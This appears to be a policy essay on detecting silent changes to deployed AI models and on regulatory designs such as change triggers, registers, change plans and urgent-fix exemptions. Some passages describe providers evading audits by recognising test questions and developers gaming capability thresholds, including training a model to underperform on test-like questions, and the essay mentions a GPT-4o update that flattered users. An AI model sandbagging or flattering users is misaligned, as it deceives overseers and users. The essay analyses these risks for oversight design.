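Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) drew wide attention to the subject with *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. According to the first version of the paper, as quoted in Futurism's *Model Behavior*, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%.

The critique *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* points out that every number in the study's test was prime. It also tests composite numbers and finds that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". On a test containing only primes, that change in the default guess would look like the loss of nearly all the model's skill. The study also marked code as a failure if it didn't run exactly as delivered, and the June version had started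 adding text around its code. The critique concludes that the model's behaviour had changed but that the study offered no evidence of lost capability.

Chen and colleagues revised the test to use 500 primes and 500 composites, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. Always answering "prime" would score 50%, so the March version was doing better than that. The critique's result probably differs because it removed numbers with small factors, while the revised study kept them, and numbers like 16,450 are easy to recognise as composite. The June version had also largely stopped working through the steps when asked to, which fits the critics' view that the drop reflected a change in behaviour. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%. James Zou, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was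 very hard to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

The study showed how much a model can change in three months, but it did not catch a silent update, because OpenAI had openly labelled both snapshots. On a task of counting certain numbers in a range, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers differed between March and June. When the researchers asked the same version twice, its final answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

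### Testing whether two models are the same

Accuracy on a task is a coarse measure, because two models can get the same score with very different answers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) instead compares the text of two sets of answers. The test pairs answers and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If answers from the same set match at more positions than answers from different sets, the two sets probably come from different models.

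The test used 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, it had a median power of 77.4%, so it caught a typical alteration, such as a quantised or watermarked model, about three times in four. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code by looking at how the model continued Wikipedia articles. An auditor may therefore notice an update without having to guess what subject it concerns.

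The researchers then tested 31 commercial endpoints (each one company's service for one model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed from those of the weights Meta had published. At the 1% false-alarm rate used, the test should wrongly flag fewer than one of the 31 on average. The differences could have come from a faulty setting rather than a different model.

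Unlike most audits, this one had a reference model to compare against, because anyone can download Llama. Nobody outside OpenAI can download GPT-6, so an outsider can only compare its current answers with older ones, and cannot learn whether the older answers came from the version OpenAI evaluated.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tried such tests against a provider that wants to hide a substitution. Text classifiers distinguished quantised models from the originals no better than chance. The test from Gao and colleagues had less than a 20% chance of detecting quantisation in a smaller model. With a larger model, it became useless when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. The provider could also recognise well-known test questions and answer those with the original model.

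An honest provider can produce the same kind of mixture by accident during a staged rollout. An auditor may miss an A/B test entirely. If a developer gives a candidate model to 1% of accounts, an auditor with five accounts has about a 5% chance of receiving it.

### Cheaper tests

Regular monitoring has to be cheap, so the test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) sends only the prompt "x" and asks for one token. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a probability, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test records these numbers. They vary slightly even when the model stays the same, partly because a server processes many requests together, so the test compares averages. It can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

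*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that needs only a model's text output. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. The test uses prompts for which two tokens are almost exactly tied as the most likely first token. At the least random setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but with these prompts it switches between the two. Even a tiny change to the model's weights can break the tie.

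Suppose Heron answers such a prompt with "red" or "blue" equally often, and both words appeared among 50 earlier answers. If the auditor asks three more times, an unchanged Heron has a 25% chance (2 × (1/2)³) of giving the same word each time and so appearing to have changed. With ten answers, the chance falls to about 0.2% (2 × (1/2)¹⁰). The researchers kept the cost down by taking three answers to each of five prompts and averaging the differences.

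The table compares the methods on small open models that the researchers altered. Accuracy is the chance that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The two studies used different sets of models, and the costs assume hourly tests at the price of GPT-4.1.

| Study | Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
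| 2025 | 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| 2025 | Model equality test | 0.67 | $146 |
| 2025 | Log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| 2026 | Model equality test, least random setting | 0.88 | $67 |
| 2026 | Tied prompts | 0.90 | $2.20 |

Cost is therefore no longer a serious obstacle, but false alarms still are. An hourly test runs 8,760 times a year, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 88 false alarms. To limit these, both teams counted only large or lasting shifts when they monitored commercial services.

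The 2025 study followed 189 endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, about one per endpoint every fourteen months. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to stay the same. The 2026 study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight changes. Only one was confirmed by a provider's changelog, in which Together AI recorded a redirection from one Mistral model to a different one.

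These results come mostly from cheaper models, because the 2026 study excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, which rules out most frontier models. Its method also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers could not see the first token. If leading developers hide their models' reasoning, the cheapest text-only test may not work on the models regulators most need to check.

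### Harmless alarms and missed changes

A detected change may not matter. The log-probability test reacts to new chips or server software as well as to new weights, and its results don't show which of these changed. One of the 37 suspected changes seems to have been a superficial change in how the service split text into tokens. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance their test measured and the difference in coding accuracy.

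The log-probability test found no change in any of 19 OpenAI endpoints, but Ristea and Mavroudis found OpenAI's fingerprints unstable even for dated snapshots. The studies covered different endpoints and probably different periods, so both results could be right. OpenAI may also often change its servers in ways that barely affect the answers, or the test may have missed some small changes because its threshold was high. A changed fingerprint is therefore weak evidence of a new model.

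A cheap test can also miss an important change. A looser biology filter won't affect the answer to the prompt "x". Anthropic expected the hidden safeguard it first gave Claude Fable 5 to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At that rate, an auditor who sent 250 prompts drawn at random from ordinary traffic would have had a 7% chance of including an affected request.

Changes in how a model treats people over a long conversation need a different kind of test. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A user would care far more about that reversal than about a broken tie between two words. But none of the drift studies reviewed there, including this one, reports the smallest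 change its method can reliably measure, so it is hard to know what they missed.

### Chatbots are harder to test

Most of these methods test models through an API rather than through the chatbots most people use. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that a chatbot's filters and system prompt can greatly change its answers.

In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the chat websites and the closest matching APIs, within seconds of each other. The APIs scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as the one between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 in the API. Copying the chatbot's system prompt and settings into the API did not reliably remove the gap.

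The chatbot tests were also slow. The researchers sent no more than 150 queries in three hours to respect the providers' limits, and they waited two hours whenever a site blocked them for exceeding its limit. They matched each chatbot to an API model as well as they could, but the companies generally don't reveal which snapshot produced an answer. They also could not rule out that some of their accounts were in an A/B test.

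A regulator that monitored only APIs would have missed two of the failures described earlier. OpenAI put the flattering GPT-4o update into ChatGPT before developers could get it through the API, and the spring 2026 faults in Claude Code did not affect Anthropic's API.

### Contracts that may forbid testing

Six of the nine providers have terms that may restrict benchmarking, according to Abraham and Bucknall. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services for competing products, which could plausibly cover benchmarking. Both kinds of term count as restrictions in the scorecard. This is a strict reading, because a university that publishes test results is not obviously building a competitor.

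Researchers test these companies' models despite the terms, but a company could close an auditor's account after an unwelcome finding. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products, and press reports listed benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic. But losing access would do more damage to an audit that needs a year of uninterrupted access than to a single test.

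### What deployment logs could add

Abraham and Bucknall did not measure changes to closed weights, the content of system prompts or the routing of requests, because outsiders cannot observe them. A provider can record all of these in its deployment logs, along with the filters, tools and computing limits in use at any moment.

A day after Heron's update of July 8, an outside test might show that the answers had shifted. The log could show that the alias moved at 10 a.m. to a snapshot with a particular hash, that the prompt and filters stayed the same, and that 1% of users had been getting this snapshot since June 20. From this, a regulator could date the change, count the people it reached at each stage, and check whether the hash matches the snapshot in the safety report. The regulator could also look up which version produced a harmful answer, which is still unclear in the Grok case. None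 of this requires reading users' conversations, because the log only needs to record which configuration handled each request.

Logs are less useful for deciding whether a change matters. An entry for the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have listed a new snapshot and perhaps a new reward signal. Someone would still have had to talk to the model to discover that it flattered users.

The provider also writes the logs, and could leave something out. Cai and colleagues consider hardware the most robust protection against this. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can certify which software and weights it is running. In their test with a small Llama model on one chip, it reduced throughput by less than 3% when the server handled 64 requests at once, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The overhead might be larger for a frontier model spread over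 many chips. Providers would have to adopt the system, and outsiders would have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead.

A regulator could also compare the logs with outside tests and require the provider to explain any lasting shift that began on a day with no log entry. Researchers have no power to demand an explanation. In the summer of 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

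## Rules that could work for a model that keeps changing

Even if a regulator could make developers explain every change in a model's behaviour, it would still have to decide what they must do about each one. Several kinds of rule would let it do this without having to identify a launch.

### Triggers based on what a change does

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace phrases such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

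- A capability trigger requires a full new evaluation. It applies when an update moves benchmark scores beyond a threshold, significantly changes what the model refuses on a fixed set of safety prompts, or adds a dangerous ability the model lacked before.
- A drift trigger requires updated documentation. It applies when answers to a large set of prompts shift by more than a calibrated amount, even if the model is no more capable.
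- A component trigger requires a log entry within a fixed period. It applies when the provider changes a part of the service such as the system prompt, a filter, the router or a tool.

Correcting a typo in Heron's system prompt would therefore require one log entry, while a snapshot that doubled Heron's hacking score would need a full evaluation.

The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have met the drift trigger if the prompts had included personal conversations. But OpenAI would only have had to provide new documentation, when users needed the model to be tested for flattery. A large shift in how a model responds to people should also require an evaluation. The refusal test is too broad because it covers changes in either direction, so a provider that tightened a filter could need the same full evaluation as one that loosened it.

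Full evaluations take much longer than benchmarks. Under the European Commission's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A developer that met the capability trigger every month would be evaluating almost all the time. It might respond by shipping fewer, larger updates, which would make it harder to find the cause when something goes wrong.

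Developers can also object that any threshold is arbitrary. Abraham and Bucknall call their own numbers illustrative and don't try to settle which behaviours should matter. But applying a word like "material" also requires a threshold, which each developer can currently set privately. If a published threshold of 5 points is wrong, critics can at least show that.

### Ten small updates

Suppose a gain of 5 points on a hacking test triggers a review, and Heron scored 40 when its developer last assessed it in full. Ten updates then add 1 point each. If the developer compares each version with the one before it, Heron reaches 50 without a review. If it compares each version with the last fully assessed one, the fifth update reaches 45 and triggers a review. The baseline then moves to 45, so the tenth update triggers another.

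Makers of medical software already work with a fixed baseline. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) tells them to compare every modified device with the most recently cleared version. They should apply again once the cumulative effect of their changes is large enough, even if no single change was large enough on its own.

The EU Code also limits how far small changes can add up without a full assessment. A provider can claim that a model is "similarly safe or safer" only by comparing it with a reference model that has had a full assessment or was on the market before the Code was published. The provider therefore can't use version 2 as the reference for version 3 if version 2 qualified only by its similarity to version 1.

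For this to work, only a full assessment should move the baseline. If a quick automated check could move it, the developer could run one after every update and go back to comparing each version only with the one before it.

Measurement error remains a problem. On a test with 400 questions, chance alone typically moves the score difference between two versions by about 3.5 points, if their errors are independent. A 5-point threshold would flag about 8% of versions that hadn't improved. Reducing the typical error to 1 point would take nearly 5,000 questions.

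### Why developers would optimise for the test

A threshold gives developers a reason to manage the score instead of the risk. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it.

A capability trigger gives developers a reason to aim for low scores. Suppose ten candidate snapshots of Heron all have a true score of 45, and the developer tests each one once on 400 questions. If the errors are independent, the lowest result will be about 41 on average. By shipping that candidate, the developer avoids a review without falsifying anything. A less honest developer could train the model to do badly on questions that resemble the test. When the rule uses a safety test, developers may be tempted to train on similar prompts until the model passes, even if it behaves no better elsewhere.

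Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving qualified outsiders prompts that are not public, but they accept that neither would eliminate the problem. If a regulator draws 400 new questions each quarter from a large pool, memorised answers help little, but the developer can still train on that type of question. Rotation also makes scores from different quarters hard to compare, because one set of questions may be harder than another. A tester can solve this by giving the same new questions to the baseline version and the latest one, but only if the provider keeps the baseline available.

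A secret test may stay secret only until its first use, because the prompts pass through the provider's servers. The EU Code forbids providers to undermine outside evaluations by storing or analysing the test runs without the evaluators' express permission, but this would be hard to enforce. Secrecy also creates a fairness problem, because developers can't tell before launch whether an update will trigger a review and can't easily contest the result. Publishing each set of questions after retiring it would help.

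Neither method finds behaviour that nobody thought to test for. A secret set of hacking questions would not have revealed that GPT-4o flattered people. Outsiders doing open-ended research are more likely to find such behaviour, which is one reason to adopt the legal protection that Abraham and Bucknall propose for good-faith benchmarking. To qualify, researchers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period.

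### Change plans approved in advance

Medical regulators can approve a series of future changes at once. Under the U.S. Code's *§ 360e–4*, a manufacturer doesn't need a new application for a change that is consistent with an approved "predetermined change control plan". The current guidance for AI devices is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, a presentation by an agency official, summarises the three parts of a plan:

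1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make and the performance each should achieve.
2. The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

A predetermined change control plan for a program that looks for pneumonia in X-rays might let the manufacturer retrain it on images from new brands of scanner and release the new version without another application, provided that version finds at least 92% of the cases in a fresh set of images. IMDRF, an international forum of device regulators, expects a plan to include a mechanism that blocks any change that doesn't meet the plan's criteria (*Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control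 Plans*, 2026).

A plan covers only the changes it lists, and only if the manufacturer follows the protocol when making them. It can't extend the device's original intended use, so the pneumonia program couldn't start diagnosing cancer. Revising the plan will usually require a new authorisation, according to IMDRF. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the current guidance replaced, warned that departing from a plan would generally make a device "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction.

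Heron's developer might get approval for six months of post-training updates, as long as every version scores less than 5 points above the baseline on hacking and does no worse than the baseline on tests of honesty and flattery. The developer could ship updates within those limits without waiting. For OpenAI's April 2025 update, the impact assessment would have been the most useful part of such a plan, because it has to consider the changes together, and each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial alone. Even so, the plan would probably have caught the problem only if its criteria had included flattery.

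A chatbot, however, has no single intended use to limit the changes a plan allows. Guerrieri raises a similar doubt about generative AI for mental health, asking how specific the planned changes can be and what limits automatic updates would need. For Heron, the limits would have to come from test results, so the plan would have all the weaknesses of tests. The plan could still handle routine updates, which are most of what a developer ships.

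The EU Code already requires part of such a plan. In their model reports, providers must outline the techniques they intend to use over the next six months and how future versions may differ in capabilities and propensities. The AI Office receives this information but doesn't approve the changes.

Advance approval would require more staff. IMDRF expects that plans will make applications slower to prepare and more complex to review. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter wanted the EU's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people, even for a system without advance approval.

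It would also give officials more power over products. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, says that the Trump administration is regularly blocking releases of frontier models based on unspecified criteria. A written plan would at least commit officials to criteria in advance. Plans are optional for medical devices and should be optional here too, so that a developer without one could still release updates under the ordinary rules.

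### Reports by the calendar

A regulator could require developers to report every quarter or every six months on the models they are currently serving. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models. Under such a law, a company could have to report every quarter without anyone deciding whether an update counts as a release.

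Technical trends also favour this design. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that model thresholds designed before reasoning models would have missed them, because their new skills came from post-training. It adds that researchers are working on continual learning, in which a model's weights would change constantly. If Heron's weights changed every night, a rule requiring a report on each version would produce 365 reports a year, compared with four under a quarterly rule.

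Reports due on fixed dates would cover silent updates, long previews and small gains that never reach a threshold. The work they require is predictable, and a developer that has changed nothing could file a one-line statement. But they can arrive late. The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users was live for about five days, so a report filed every six months, covering only the version live on the due date, would have had about a 3% chance of describing it.

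Each report should therefore cover every version served since the previous report. That would have put the April update on record, though perhaps not until months after OpenAI withdrew it. Scheduled reports are better suited to slow changes than to emergencies. A developer could also delay a risky update until the day after a report is due, so the regulator should be able to ask for an extra report at any time.

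### Duties that grow with the number of users

A flaw that harms one user in 100,000 each week would harm about one person a week in a test with 100,000 users, and 5,000 people a week in an app with 500 million. This is an argument for light duties while a version has few users and heavier ones as it gains more. The EU Code lists the number of users among the possible sources of systemic risk.

A rule might use these tiers, with invented figures:

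| People who have used the version | What the developer must do first |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 | Record the version |
| 100,000 to 10 million | Run automated tests, including tests of how the model treats people |
| More than 10 million | Publish the test results and what the earlier stages revealed |

Kestrel's A/B test on 1% of users would reach 5 million people, so the developer would have to run the automated tests before expanding the A/B test beyond 100,000 users. If it instead tested Kestrel on only 0.02% of users, or 100,000 people, it would only need to record the test. Rejected candidates would then require almost no paperwork, while an update for the whole app would get the most attention. A staged rollout would also become more useful, because the developer would have to report what it learned at each stage before continuing.

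The user count should include everyone who has used a version, not only current users. It should also combine versions that share a baseline. Otherwise, a developer could give slightly different snapshots to several groups and keep each group below 10 million. API use would have to be estimated.

The number of users is a poor guide to the risk of misuse, since a single criminal may be enough. The Code notes that some risks grow with a model's reach, while in others a few people can cause disproportionate harm. User tiers therefore suit harms that build up over many conversations, such as flattery, bias and emotional dependence. Rules on hacking or biological weapons should depend on capability and apply from the first user.

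### A register of every version served

All these designs need a reliable record of what the developer served and when. A register would give each version a fixed identifier and contain the same details as a deployment log, including the hash of the weights and the number of users. It would also identify the fully assessed version used as the baseline. Unlike a private log, the register would go to the regulator, and outsiders could see part of it.

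The cost of compliance should be modest, because providers already need much of this information to run and repair their services. Replicate's hashed versions show that fixed identifiers are practical. Anthropic has documented fixed identifiers for its models since the Claude 4.6 generation, according to Abraham and Bucknall.

Companies that host other developers' models would have to register too. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model until September 10, 143 days later. A register that covered only Anthropic's API would have shown the model as withdrawn while Amazon's customers could still use it.

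A register would also let a regulator measure disclosure. Abraham and Bucknall suggest calculating the share of deployed versions that have no changelog entry. If Heron's developer served 40 versions in a year and its changelog described 28, that share would be 30%. Outsiders can't currently calculate this because they don't know how many versions were deployed.

Software can write and search the register's entries, so nobody has to read them all, even if many are trivial. Developers might also object to revealing information useful to attackers and competitors, so the public part could contain only identifiers, dates and links to safety reports, and the regulator could keep details of filters and prompts confidential.

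### Urgent fixes

A rule with a waiting period needs an exemption for urgent fixes, such as withdrawing a bad update or repairing a filter that somebody has learned to bypass.

The FDA's 2017 guidance on device changes is a useful starting point. A change probably needs no new application if it is made solely to strengthen cybersecurity and has no other effect on the device, or if it only restores the device to its last cleared specification. But a change intended to significantly affect safety, for example by reducing a known risk, probably does need one, because an attempted improvement can also go wrong. Applied to chatbots, the last rule would have made OpenAI wait before changing GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the model's flattery.

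An exemption for AI models could be worded like this:

1. A developer may deploy a change without waiting if the change restores a version it served before, only restricts what users can do, or repairs a specific fault that the developer has described in writing.
2. The developer must not include any unrelated change.
3. The new version must stay below the capability threshold, measured from the last fully assessed version.
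4. The developer must register the change within 24 hours and send the regulator its reasons and test results within 14 days.
5. A repair may stay in place for more than 30 days only if the developer has completed any assessment that the change would normally require.

OpenAI could have used this exemption for both its new system prompt and its return to the March version of GPT-4o. xAI could have used it to remove Grok's old instructions.

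A developer could abuse the exemption by adding an improvement to a repair. The second condition forbids this, but it is hard to enforce for post-training, because training a model against flattery may also improve or damage its other skills. An investigator would have to compare the training data with the stated fault. The developer could also describe ordinary product work as the repair of a fault, or replace one temporary repair with another every 29 days. The regulator should count the 30 days from the first repair of a given fault and should be able to suspend the exemption for a developer that uses it unusually often.

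Urgent fixes can cause harm even when developers make them in good faith. If a developer restores an old version, it may lack protection against attacks discovered since it was replaced. It may also have the same fault as the new one, as the March version of GPT-4o did. Restricting a service can hurt people, for example if a stricter filter blocks questions about an overdose. These risks are reasons to review urgent fixes soon after deployment, but they don't justify delaying them.

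### A rule that slows only product launches

A legislature that wanted to slow products without slowing research could combine these rules. The waiting period would apply only when people outside a vetted group could get capabilities well above those of the last fully assessed version, whether through a new model, an update under an old name, a looser filter or more computing per answer. The register would cover every version served to outsiders, and reports due on fixed dates would cover changes too small to trigger a wait. Tests for harms such as flattery would depend on the number of users.

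Suppose the threshold is 5 points on the hacking test, the wait is 30 days after a full assessment, and the last fully assessed version of Heron scored 40.

| What Heron's developer does | Does it have to wait? | What else it owes |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a successor and experiments with it | No | Nothing under this rule |
| Lets employees use the successor, which scores 60 | No | Nothing under this rule |
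| Gives the successor to outside evaluators | No | A register entry |
| Gives it to forty vetted companies for their own work | No | A safety report by the first day |
| Tests it on 1% of the app's users | Yes | A full assessment first |
| Opens it to everyone | Yes, unless the wait is already over | A full assessment first |
| Ships an update to Heron that scores 43 | No | A register entry, and tests that depend on the number of users |
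| Loosens a filter, so that users can get results worth 55 points | Yes | A full assessment first |
| Goes back to last month's version of Heron | No | A register entry within 24 hours, then a review |

The A/B test has to wait because its users are members of the public, not a vetted group. An approved change plan could define in advance which updates count as routine, but an update that greatly increases dangerous capabilities would still have to wait.

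If the full assessment takes 20 business days and the wait another 30 days, the public would get a large gain about two months after the developer finished the model. The developer could still release smaller gains immediately, as long as they totaled less than 5 points. It could also keep training during the wait and substitute a better version if that version stayed within 5 points of the one under assessment.

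The rule would not restrict pre-training, post-training, experiments or internal use. The developer could therefore spend those two months using the successor to build the next model. A legislature that wanted to slow this research would need a separate limit on training or internal use.

A developer could also sell the successor's work without giving anyone outside the company access to the model. Its employees could run the model on clients' problems and send back the answers. The clients would get much of the benefit of a product launch, but a rule based on access would not count this as a release. The drafter could close this gap by treating such a service as access when the model does most of the work. Regulators would then have to judge how much of the work the employees did.
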